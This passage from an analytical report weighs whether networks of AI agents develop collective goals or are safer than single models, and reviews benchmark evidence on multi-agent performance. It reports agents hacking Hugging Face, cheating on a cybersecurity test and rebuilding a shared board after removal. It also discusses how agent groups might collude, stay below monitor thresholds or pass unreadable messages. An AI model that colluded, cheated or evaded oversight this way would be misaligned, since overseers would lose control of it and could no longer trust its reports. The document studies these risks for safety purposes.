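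Their example of an emergent capability comes from chemistry. One narrow AI system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third synthesises chemicals. Joined in a loop that tests each result and tries again, they could design dangerous compounds far beyond what any one of them could design alone. A narrow tool is safe partly because it lacks long-term memory or the ability to plan, and other systems in a network can supply what it lacks. The example is also closer than most to a multimodal network, since its members would presumably have to handle text, molecular structures and laboratory equipment.

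As an example of an emergent goal, Hammond and colleagues imagine a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot's job is only to increase engagement or filter out content that users dislike, but together the bots steadily shift users' political views. Hammond and colleagues also suggest that agents that depend on each other might act in ways that preserve the group, even if none would act to preserve itself.

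Whether the bots have a collective goal depends on what a goal is. Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing goals to a system only when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. If engineers removed one bot and the others changed their behaviour so that the political shift continued, it would be useful to describe the group as having a political goal. If the shift stopped, it was probably a side effect.

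Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that all this is speculative. Emergent agency is the only risk in their report without a case study. They knew of termite-inspired robots that build large structures without central control, but they knew of no examples of collective agency among advanced agents such as those based on language models.

### A causal test for collective agency

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn the idea of useful prediction into a formal test. It works roughly as follows:

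1. Describe the group in detail, including what each member chooses, what it tries to maximise and how the choices affect the outcome.
2. Write a simpler model in which one agent with one goal makes the choices for the group.
3. Change something in the detailed model, such as the reward for an outcome, and make the corresponding change in the simple one.
4. Compare the results. If the two models agree after every such change, the group counts as a single agent with that goal.

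In symbols, the test requires that

P(τ(V); y) = P\*(V\*; ω(y))

Here V and V\* are the sets of variables in the detailed and simple models, and P and P\* are the probabilities those models give. The function τ translates detailed outcomes into the simple model's terms, y is a change to the detailed model, and ω translates that change.

Changes in conditions matter because a group can look purposeful by accident while conditions stay the same. The test also has to exclude goals that every outcome satisfies equally, because anything would count as an agent if such goals were allowed. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore look for behaviour that varies with circumstances.

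They apply the test to a common machine learning design called actor-critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and tries only to predict accurately. The actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose action A leads to a good state 20% of the time and action B does so 70% of the time, and the chance of a reward is 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 otherwise. An accurate critic gives A a value of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 and B a value of 0.66, so the actor picks B. Swapping the two chances of reward changes the values to 0.74 and 0.34, so the actor picks A. A single agent that maximised reward would make the same choices as the pair. The pair therefore passes the test for having the goal of maximising reward, although neither member has that goal on its own.

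Agents that share the same goal can still fail the test. Suppose two agents each choose X or Y. Both receive 1 point if they both choose X, 2 points if they both choose Y, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick Y for both. Two separate agents can get stuck on X, because whichever one switched first would lose its point. If each instead chooses assuming the other will adapt, they both pick Y and the pair behaves as one agent. A hundred copies of a model with identical instructions might therefore still fail.

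Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict each country's new pollution level by treating the country as one agent. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would not change.

| Voting rule | Error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Choose the level with the greatest total benefit, with payments that reward honest voting | 95.0% lower |
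| Choose the median vote | 88.6% lower |
| Let one randomly chosen citizen decide | 9.3% higher |

The citizens were the same each time, so how much a group resembles an agent depends on how it combines its members' choices. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because adding up the citizens' preferences gives exactly the kind of formula the simple model assumes. The last result may partly reflect how hard it is to predict a random choice. This is a guess, but if the general pattern carries over to AI agents, a better orchestrator could make a network more like a single agent as well as more capable.

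The framework can also provide some reassurance. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group cannot be an agent in any meaningful sense if its members keep the same strategies whatever else changes. The proof does not cover groups whose members revise their strategies when circumstances change.

So far this is a mathematical foundation with small examples, and Jørgensen and colleagues leave its use on language-model agents to future work. One company could run the test on its own agents, since it can change their conditions and record what they do. In a federated network, probably no party could change conditions or record behavior for the whole group. A network that passed the test would not necessarily be capable, because agency and intelligence are different properties.

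### Why rogue groups might become more ambitious

Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation expects rogue groups of agents to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, because of how groups form, change and survive. Anderson made this argument in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* in August 2026.

An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, skills and access than one with a modest goal. It is less likely to succeed alone and has more reason to recruit others, so the groups that form will tend to have ambitious goals. If agents within a group occasionally pick up new goals, ambitious goals may also spread further than modest ones, because they give an agent more reason to seek influence. Anderson regards this spread within groups as more speculative.

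When monitors or chance events break up groups, the most covert and persistent ones are the most likely to survive. Accounts of these groups may then enter the training data of later models and make those models more likely to form groups, although Anderson does not expect a large effect.

Anderson concedes that the main recent case, in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, is mixed evidence. The agents mostly looked for other agents after getting stuck, and they re-established their message board after OpenAI cleared the original. But the group kept to the unambitious goal of cheating on a cybersecurity test. Agents were also unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so the group may have attracted misbehaving agents more than it created them. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring systems and was using models with reduced refusals, so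 the case is harder to generalise to ordinary use.

Anderson is most persuasive on how groups form, but partly confuses ambition with difficulty, since an agent with a modest but impossible task will also get stuck. Anderson expects this to matter less as agents improve, because the ones that still get stuck will mostly be those with the most ambitious goals. That seems right as long as developers do not keep setting impossible tasks. The argument about survival is weaker because a group can persist without its goal becoming more ambitious, as when it keeps re-forming to cheat on the same test.

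All of these processes require that agents can reach each other. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, suggests that more capable agents will increasingly build their own communication systems, and that these could make it easier for the agents to develop misaligned goals. If so, limiting the official connections between agents may not prevent groups from forming.

### From ability to pursuit

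The weakest step in this view is the one from "the group can do more" to "the group pursues something." The network that diagnosed the faulty pump did what neither its image model nor its sound model could do alone. But it did so because an engineer asked, and it did nothing further after it answered.

Tomašev and colleagues support the step with an analogy to corporations, which can have beliefs and aims that differ from those of their employees. The analogy shows that a group can be an agent, but not that connecting its members is enough to make it one. People design a corporation to act as a unit by giving it a board, accounts and salaries. Agent protocols carry tasks and results, but provide nothing that would hold the members to a common aim.

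A capable network can still become dangerous because someone gives it a harmful goal. The chemistry network would become dangerous if its user wanted a poison. The goal could also come from the orchestrator if its training had gone wrong, and testing the orchestrator alone might reveal the problem. In both cases the network adds to what a person or a model can achieve, but the goal has an identifiable source.

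The harder case is a goal that arises from the interaction itself. The July 2026 incident is probably the best candidate so far. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the "collective". A group goal predicts that behaviour better than an agent's own task does. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) describes the group as having "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". The group's projects continued as individual agents came and went, but some agents disobeyed its instructions.

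This incident is stronger evidence than Hammond and colleagues had in 2025, but it does not show that agents with different aims can combine into a group with an aim that none of them had. Its agents already shared an objective, and they ran on a few models from one company. The incident is even weaker evidence about agents from different firms, which have less in common.

A group of AI systems can cause serious harm without having a collective goal. The moderation bots could distort an election as a side effect, and trading agents could cause a crash without any of them trying to. But whether the group has a goal affects what would stop the harm. Regulators can end a side effect by removing its cause, for example by changing a trading rule. A group that pursued a goal would adapt to the new rule and look for another way to achieve it.

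## The view that many limited systems are safer than one powerful model

Other researchers think joining many limited systems is one of the safer ways to build very capable AI. Nobody can yet understand a large model's internal workings well enough to rule out harmful aims. If many limited systems split the work instead, each has a small job and people can check what passes between them. This view rests mainly on theory and proposed designs, not on experiments with federated multimodal networks.

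### Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler set out the fullest version of this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The report describes Comprehensive AI Services, a collection of services that can together do any task because some of them develop new services. Each service receives a request, works on it for a limited time with limited computing, returns a result and stops. Drexler objected to the common assumption that very capable AI would instead be a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world.

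Drexler's main example is translation. A system that translates chemistry textbooks and historical novels needs to know a lot about chemistry and history, but its task ends when the translation is done. Acquiring money or preventing people from switching it off would not improve the translation. Such aims are useful mainly to a system with a goal that extends far into the future, and Drexler argues that a highly intelligent system does not need such a goal.

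Drexler also separates learning from performing. People do both at once, but a deployed model's weights are normally fixed, so users get the same system that testers examined. Improvements come from a separate development process, which people can direct.

Services also do not necessarily form a single agent. Two of them can compete for a job, or one can criticise another's work, and a client can consult either. Drexler adds that a system with fixed behaviour cannot negotiate or adapt to suit another system's purpose. The proof by Jørgensen and colleagues about groups whose members never change strategy supports this under certain technical conditions.

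### Checks between services

Developers may not understand how a neural network represents information, but they can control what information it receives. A component cannot pass on facts that it never had and cannot infer, however it encodes its messages. Developers can also learn from which services a system calls. Drexler notes that a food-production system would normally call services for cooking and delivery. If it called one for making neurotoxins, that could trigger a warning, even if nobody could interpret how either system works internally.

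Services can also check each other. Drexler would have several systems propose answers and several others look for faults. The systems could collude to deceive people, but Drexler thinks this is easy to prevent if there are many of them, trained differently and with no memory of earlier tasks, because a single critic that does not join in can expose the deception.

Suppose each critic detects a deceptive answer half the time. If five critics make independent mistakes, the probability that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If the five are copies of one critic and all miss the same answers, the probability stays at 50%. More critics also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of good answers, at least one of five independent critics will flag about 23% of them.

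Groups of copies therefore offer little of this protection. A federated network could offer more, unless all its members are built on the same base model. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were close to Drexler's worst case because they had so much in common and could leave each other messages.

Conventional software has a precedent for building a secure system from breakable parts. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system that lets each component use only the memory and other resources it has explicit permission to use. An attacker who takes over one component gains only that component's access, and a mathematical proof confirms that the isolation works.

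Such a proof covers access, but not what one model can lead another to do. In the pump example, an image model with no access to the firm's accounts could still describe the damage wrongly and cause the orchestrator to order an expensive part.

### Would services stay separate?

Richard Ngo argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that each service in Drexler's plan becomes harder to make safe as it becomes more powerful, but that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

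One difficulty is that some work does not divide well. Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and revise it, while writing the reply. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that did the writing. Training a whole system at once also tends to work better than having people design its parts and the connections between them, but then nobody may know what each part does. Ngo points out that the lobes of a brain would count as "services" if a service did not need a known task.

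Drexler expects developers to keep combining distinct parts because they already do. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for instance, has components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting what people mean.

Events since 2019 favour Ngo on this point. Drexler predicted that an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path", because unused abilities cost money. Language models now translate and plan with the same weights, and many also process images and sound. A developer can still give such a model one short task and no memory, but only its instructions and permissions keep it to that task. This protects less well than a lack of ability, because an attacker or a careless user may be able to change the instructions.

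Competition could also remove the boundaries. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on how another system carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and may combine its narrow systems into one that makes the decisions and pursues an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

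Drexler nevertheless thinks the pressure to hand over strategic decisions is weak. Speed matters in trading or combat, but strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes, and people can evaluate the advice they receive. This seems right for deciding whether to build a factory, but less so for the many small decisions that together determine a strategy. A firm that lets agents set its prices, choose its suppliers and schedule its staff may have few strategic decisions left to make.

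Ngo's other concern is the service that coordinates the rest, which is the orchestrator in current systems. It would need a broad understanding of the world to combine services for any task, and it would have to work for long periods to carry out complex plans. If it had a harmful goal, it could use harmless services to achieve it. Ngo expects Drexler to answer that bounded services could do the coordinating too, so they would still disagree about whether the divided version can compete.

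Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Ngo accepts that a superintelligent system of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified superintelligent agent. They disagree mainly about whether companies would build the system of services first, and whether it would last once someone built a unified agent.

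### Governing what passes between agents

Tomašev and colleagues, whose patchwork AGI hypothesis is a main source of alarm about networks, also write that a multi-agent system may prove "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. To make a single model safe, developers have to shape an internal process they do not fully understand. But the exchanges in a network happen outside the models, where someone can record, delay or block them.

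For example, a market operator could require agents that run code to use a slow, closely monitored gateway when calling agents that hold data. If agents suddenly began trading much faster or creating new tools at an unusual rate, automatic controls could raise the cost of each exchange or pause part of the market. The operator could do all this without knowing how any agent works inside.

Such rules also address a problem that training each agent well does not solve. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) warns that a group of agents can be misaligned even if each member is aligned.

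But the advantage depends on exchanges passing through something the operator controls. Tomašev and colleagues describe a purpose-built market, separated from the open internet, in which every agent has a registered owner. One company could build such a market for its own agents, or a group of firms could agree to use one. Agents that meet on the open internet have no such operator, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that centralised oversight of large networks may not be possible.

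The volume of messages is another obstacle. If 1,000 agents each send one message a minute, they produce 1.44 million messages a day. A person who spends 20 seconds on each can read 1,440 in an eight-hour day, so reading everything would take 1,000 people, one for every agent. Checking a random 1% would take ten people, but each message would have a 99% chance of going unread. Multimodal exchanges would probably make this worse, since listening to an hour-long recording properly takes about an hour.

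Other AI systems could do most of the reading of agents' messages, but a harmful plan may consist of messages that each look innocent. Agents may also learn to keep their activity just below the level that triggers an alarm, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping the triggers secret and changing them. Messages between agents are not always readable, especially if agents exchange KV caches instead of words.

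Safety checks also take time and computing power, so agents that skip them can charge less. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. This would work only if customers valued the certificates or a regulator required them.

Stopping a network may be harder than observing it. An agent may already have passed parts of its task to other agents, which keep working after it stops. Someone must keep track of every delegated task, and if the agents have different owners, each owner must cooperate. A central authority with power over all the agents would make this easier. But if malicious people or the network itself gained control of it, they could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons.

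The claim that networks are easier to govern is therefore convincing when a network has one owner or enforced common rules. It is much weaker for open networks, which worry Tomašev and colleagues most.

### Super-additivity as a protection against theft

Ben Goertzel, who is building a decentralised AI network with colleagues at SingularityNET, makes a different argument. An obvious danger of such a network is that someone could copy part of it, remove its beneficial goals and use the copy to do harm. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, argues that this would fail if the network were "super-additive", meaning that it could do things that no part small enough to steal could do. In simplified notation, the requirement is

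Fork(W) < θ < Cap(W)

Cap(W) is the capability of the whole network W. Fork(W) is the capability of the best system an attacker with a given budget and amount of time could build from what they extract. θ is the capability level at which a separate system could cause a catastrophe.

Goertzel's argument and the alarmed view both place the dangerous capability in the network as a whole. Testing the parts could therefore miss that capability, as the alarmed side infers, and stealing them could also fail to obtain it, as Goertzel infers.

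A super-additive network could still be easy to copy if the software that coordinates it were small. The most valuable component in Goertzel's design is a controller, which chooses the next step of reasoning using lessons from many fields. Goertzel would protect it with secret sharing, a way of splitting information into pieces that reveal nothing on their own.

For example, one way to share the digit 7 among three machines is to give two of them random digits, such as 4 and 8, and give the third the digit that makes the total end in 7, which is 5. A thief who steals two of the three digits learns nothing about the shared digit, since the missing one could be anything.

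The machines can also calculate with secret numbers without reconstructing them. Suppose they hold 1, 9 and 6 as their shares of a second secret digit, 6. Each machine adds its two shares, which gives 5, 17 and 11. These add up to 33, which has the same last digit as 7 + 6 = 13. This gives the last digit of the sum without revealing either secret. More elaborate versions of this technique, called multiparty computation, could work out the controller's next step without assembling the controller in one place. They are slow, so Goertzel would use them only for the most important choices.

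The protection depends on several conditions:

- The reasoning must really need many machines. A hundred machines can take part in a task while one does all the essential work.
- No attacker may control enough machines to reconstruct the secret, so the network must be able to detect one person posing as many participants.
- The controller must not leak. A single debugging log that recorded it in readable form could defeat the whole scheme.
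- Attackers must be unable to train a good imitation from the network's outputs. Goertzel considers this the main remaining attack, and would respond by limiting queries and making the controller depend on constantly changing information.

No working network that Goertzel describes yet meets all of these conditions. Goertzel was still developing the mathematics and the infrastructure, and expects the protection to be weak before the network has accumulated much experience. Ordinary agent networks are further from meeting the conditions, since a typical orchestrator is a program that someone can copy.

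In many cases an attacker would not need to steal the models. Someone who wanted the chemistry network that Hammond and colleagues describe might be able to rent its three members from their providers and write a new orchestrator. Super-additivity offers little protection when the parts are commercially available. It also stops helping if a single model becomes dangerous by itself, because an attacker then needs to copy only that model.

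How far a copy falls short of the network matters less than whether the copy is below θ. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel concedes that a system one-tenth as capable as the global network might be enough to create a bioweapon, and that a government might be able to rebuild much of what the network can do. Secret sharing also doesn't stop authorised users from asking for something harmful.

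Goertzel expects the network to run on ordinary computers in many places, so that nobody could enforce a pause in its development. For someone worried about networks, this is a strong reason not to build it. Secret sharing could give the computers' owners a limited way to stop it. If each protected step needs seven of ten machines, a thief must take over seven, but the owners of any four can block the step by refusing to take part. Requiring nine would make theft harder and let any two owners block a step. But the owners would have to recognise the danger in time, and the unprotected parts would keep running.

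### The factual questions in dispute

People who find networks reassuring and people who find them alarming would expect different answers to these questions:

1. Can bounded services do the most valuable work about as well and as cheaply as agents with lasting goals? If they cannot, competition will probably push companies to merge them, and the boundaries that Drexler relies on will disappear.
2. When separately trained services work together for a long time, does each keep to its own task, or do they begin to collude or behave like a single agent?
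3. Can overseers recognise a harmful plan from the exchanges between agents, and do so in time, when no single message looks harmful?
4. Can anyone stop a task once it has spread across machines that belong to different owners?
5. Does a network's most dangerous capability depend on something that outsiders cannot steal, rent or imitate? If they can rebuild it from parts that are already available, dividing it among many systems does little to keep it from them.

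## Does joining models add capability?

People who fear networks of models and people who find them reassuring mostly agree that a network can do much more than any one member. Sceptics doubt this because they think groups of agents do well in published tests mainly by using more computing, and that agents lose information each time they hand work to one another. If so, one strong general-purpose model with the same computing budget should usually match a group.

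Almost all the evidence here again comes from agents that work in text and code for one owner.

### The sceptical case

Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from Anthropic, which in 2025 attributed most of its multi-agent research system's lead over a single agent to the use of more tokens. It also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget. Using a better model may therefore improve performance more than adding agents.

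Early versions did a lot of unnecessary work. Some started 50 subagents for a simple question. When a lead agent gave its subagents only the instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one researched the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

The finished system succeeded at some tasks that a single agent failed. For example, it named every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing the work among subagents. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, although it might have finished the list if it had been given the same budget as the whole group.

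Tran and Kiela did set equal budgets in their test on text questions. These are the average scores over four models and two sets of questions:

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single agent | Best of five group designs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

At 100 tokens, neither a single agent nor a group had room for useful reasoning. The single agent led by 3 points at 1,000 tokens but by only 0.3 at 10,000, so at the larger budget dividing the work hurt these groups very little but didn't help them. A single agent with 1,000 tokens did about as well as the best group design with 10,000.

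To see why the answers differed, Tran and Kiela also compared Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone with a chain of agents that passed notes forward, using the harder set of questions. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, but it often drifted from the question. Of 1,175 questions, 124 were answered correctly only by the single agent and 72 only by the chain. In 23 of the 124, the chain's notes contained the right answer but its final reply did not, which is the kind of loss sceptics expect.

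The 72 questions also matter. Both methods answered another 265 correctly, so a judge who always chose the better answer would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent. But getting both answers costs about twice as much as getting one, and a second attempt by the single agent might have helped equally.

The single agent's advantage also depended on how much of the context was intact. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead. At 70%, the chain did clearly better, probably because working in stages helped it filter out the random tokens. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics did not put the chain ahead.

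### Six kinds of task at equal budget

Kim and colleagues tested a wider range of work. They ran up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on each of six tests, both alone and in four kinds of group. In one, the agents worked separately, and the other three used an orchestrator, direct discussion or both. Single agents and groups had the same tools and instructions, and the single agents got extra rounds of reasoning to make up for the groups' parallel work.

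On average, groups did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the average hides very large differences between tasks:

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of group | Joint gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +3.5 |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +2.9 |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | +0.6 |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −1.1 |
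| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −22.2 |

The last column favors groups because it shows only the best result among the four kinds of group on each task. On web research, for example, the agents that worked separately did 35% worse than a single agent. The gaps of about one point are weak evidence, since those two tests used only 20 problems for each combination of model and group.

Records of the agents' work explain the two extremes. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. In a group, one agent handled the recipe, a second checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. In financial analysis, one agent read news and regulations, another read company filings and a third studied operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. An agent working alone went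 through its sources one at a time and did not cover enough of them.

Coordination also uses up a fixed budget. Each attempt used about 4,800 reasoning tokens on average. A single agent spread them over 7.2 turns, or about 670 tokens per turn. Groups with both an orchestrator and direct discussion took 44.3 turns, which left about 110 tokens for each. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of turns T that n agents need:

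T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Kim and colleagues predict about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, each agent's share of a fixed budget becomes too small for good reasoning.

That limit probably depends on the budget and the model. In one test of different group sizes, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. However, total token use kept rising as teams grew, and token use doesn't measure how good the applications were.

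Kim and colleagues also found that groups tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Such tasks leave less room for improvement, but the overhead of coordination stays the same. The general pattern held up better than any other in their statistical checks, but the 45% figure is only a rough guide. Office tasks are an exception, and the full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

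If the pattern holds, groups lose their advantage on a given task as models improve. The best models in these tests, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old, so groups probably add less to the same tasks today than the table shows. But newer models also make harder tasks possible, and groups may help with those.

### Mixing different models

Most of these groups consisted of copies of one model. A federated network would usually contain different models, which might correct each other's mistakes.

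*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success in combining models. Several models answered a question, and further models read all the answers and wrote better ones. A mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge model compares answers with a reference answer. GPT-4 Omni, then a leading model, scored 57.5%. A network of weaker models seemed able to beat a stronger one.

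*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the variety of models was responsible. It compared one answer from each of six models with six answers from the best of those models, using the same model to combine the answers in both cases. The mixture scored 59.1%, and the six answers from the best model scored 65.7%.

Both methods beat the best model's single answer, which scored 53.1%. The mixture did so even though its six members averaged about 37%. It appears to have a joint gain of 6 points when compared with one answer from its best member, but its joint gain is about minus 7 points when compared with six answers from that member.

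The explanation is a trade-off between quality and variety. Across many combinations of models and settings, Li and colleagues found that both improved the result, but quality mattered more. When they added a second model after taking 30 answers from a first, one of similar ability raised accuracy by around 2%, while one about 5% worse lowered it by more than 1.5%.

Their experiment with specialists is more relevant to multimodal networks. They tested three models, the best at general knowledge, code and mathematics respectively, on questions from all three subjects. The best mixture scored 60.0%, barely more than the 59.7% from repeatedly asking the best all-round model, but the score rose to 62.7% when each question went only to the specialist in its subject.

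Li and colleagues count that last result as a success for repeated answers from one model, because only one specialist answered each question. But the full system consists of three specialists and a perfect router, and its joint gain is about 3 points. Different models helped because the system could choose between them, and blending their answers added almost nothing.

The router had an unrealistic advantage because it was given each question's subject. Routing may be easier in a multimodal network, since the file type shows whether a task needs a model that can process sound.

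Kim and colleagues also found both losses and gains when they tested 13 teams of different models on web research. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

They also found that strong subagents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. This is some evidence against what Tomašev and colleagues expect, that a better orchestrator could suddenly release a network's hidden ability. But the evidence is weak, because an orchestrator's choices make little difference when its subagents all have similar skills.

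### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests of larger groups, each made up of copies of one Claude model. In one test, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Each had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and they shared a forum where they could coordinate and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code.

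Using Claude Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million. The cooperating agents found 9.9 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents found 3.2, which looks like a large gain from cooperation.

But Anthropic had told the independent agents to focus on the projects' core directories, and about half of the group's finds were outside them. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw found. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from its freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find, and independent agents could be given the same freedom.

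A fairer comparison would let independent agents search everywhere. They might find the easy flaws too. But copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so they might all search the same places. In that case, a forum that shows what others have already searched would be a real benefit of cooperation.

Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. But the independent agents found only 9 flaws that the group had missed, so running both methods would raise the total from the group's 266 to 275. The group found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it would probably have found about 64 more by itself with another 6.5 million tokens.

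The choice of model also mattered a lot, since a cooperating group using Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws. Agents in the groups built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such groups will eventually do better than uncoordinated search, but this experiment did not show that.

### Building a game with up to 80 agents

When agents look for flaws in software, one agent missing a flaw does not stop another from finding the next. In most large software projects, the parts of the work depend more on each other, because a change to one part can break another. To test this kind of work, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based, open-world fantasy game that people could play in a web browser.

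Some groups had to organise themselves, some received a list of teams to form, and some had an agent as chief executive. These differences had little effect. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that did not suit human players.

The models did differ in how they coordinated. Agents proposed changes to a shared codebase through pull requests. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 groups opened 876 and 980 pull requests but completed few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but they avoided conflicts mainly by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 got most of its changes accepted while its agents worked in the same files.

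Newer models therefore seem to be getting better at working together. However, the test does not measure how much better a group does than a single agent, because it had no single agent for comparison. It also illustrates a limit on groups of copies, since Anthropic thinks current models have poor taste in games, and adding 70 more agents with the same taste does not help.

### Facts spread over four agents

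Another of Anthropic's tests more closely resembles a federated network, because no agent started with all the facts. Groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring someone or buying a property. The facts they shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that each held alone pointed to the right one.

Suppose four agents all know the same three advantages of house A, and each knows a different advantage of house B. A looks better to each agent alone, with three advantages to B's one. Together they know four advantages of B, so B looks better, but they can discover this only if they share what they know and take each other's information seriously.

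In 400 trials, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models were right 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, because the facts they shared misled them. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

Discussion tended to settle on information all the agents already had, as often happens in groups of people. Agents either didn't share facts that only they had, or stopped pressing them once the others seemed to agree.

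Where all the information can be put in one place, it is better to do so, as the single agent's near-perfect score indicates. But hospitals or competing firms may be unable to pool their data, so the realistic alternative to a group is an agent with only its own share of the facts. The task is designed so that such an agent would usually choose wrongly. Compared with that agent, the Mythos 5 groups probably gained a lot by working together, while the other groups failed to use most of their information.

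### Mathematics by dozens of agents

The largest achievements of agent groups so far are in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A group of agents rewrote a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step.

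Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of code and proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems in 11 days (7–17 August). The final proof uses 29,500 of those theorems. People gave no mathematical guidance except an occasional instruction about what to do next.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University had designed. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab involved, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents used this tree to choose what to prove next. They could also find existing theorems to reuse by searching plain-language descriptions of them.

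This arrangement avoids most of the losses that sceptics describe. A theorem's statement is exact, so an agent can build on it without knowing the proof, or even before a proof exists. Lean also rejects faulty proofs, which prevents one agent's mistake from spreading to the others.

It is still unclear how much the number of agents contributed, because Anthropic does not report a comparison with a single agent. The project used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem proved. A single agent writing 100 tokens per second would need almost two years to produce all six billion. Perhaps one agent with the same map could have finished the proof eventually. The failed attempts suggest that the map mattered at least as much as having many agents.

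The second, larger project concerned the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills some 15,000 pages. Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its staff directed dozens of agents to produce a computer-checked version in 24 days, with about 43.1 million lines of code.

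Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Axiom gave the project an initial blueprint, so the agents did not have to plan it from nothing. The project also found a problem in a published argument for one of the main theorems and proved that theorem a different way. Groups of agents can therefore do more than translate existing work, but here people had already divided up much of the problem.

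Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks the Fermat project shows a great deal about what formalisation can now do but nothing new about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

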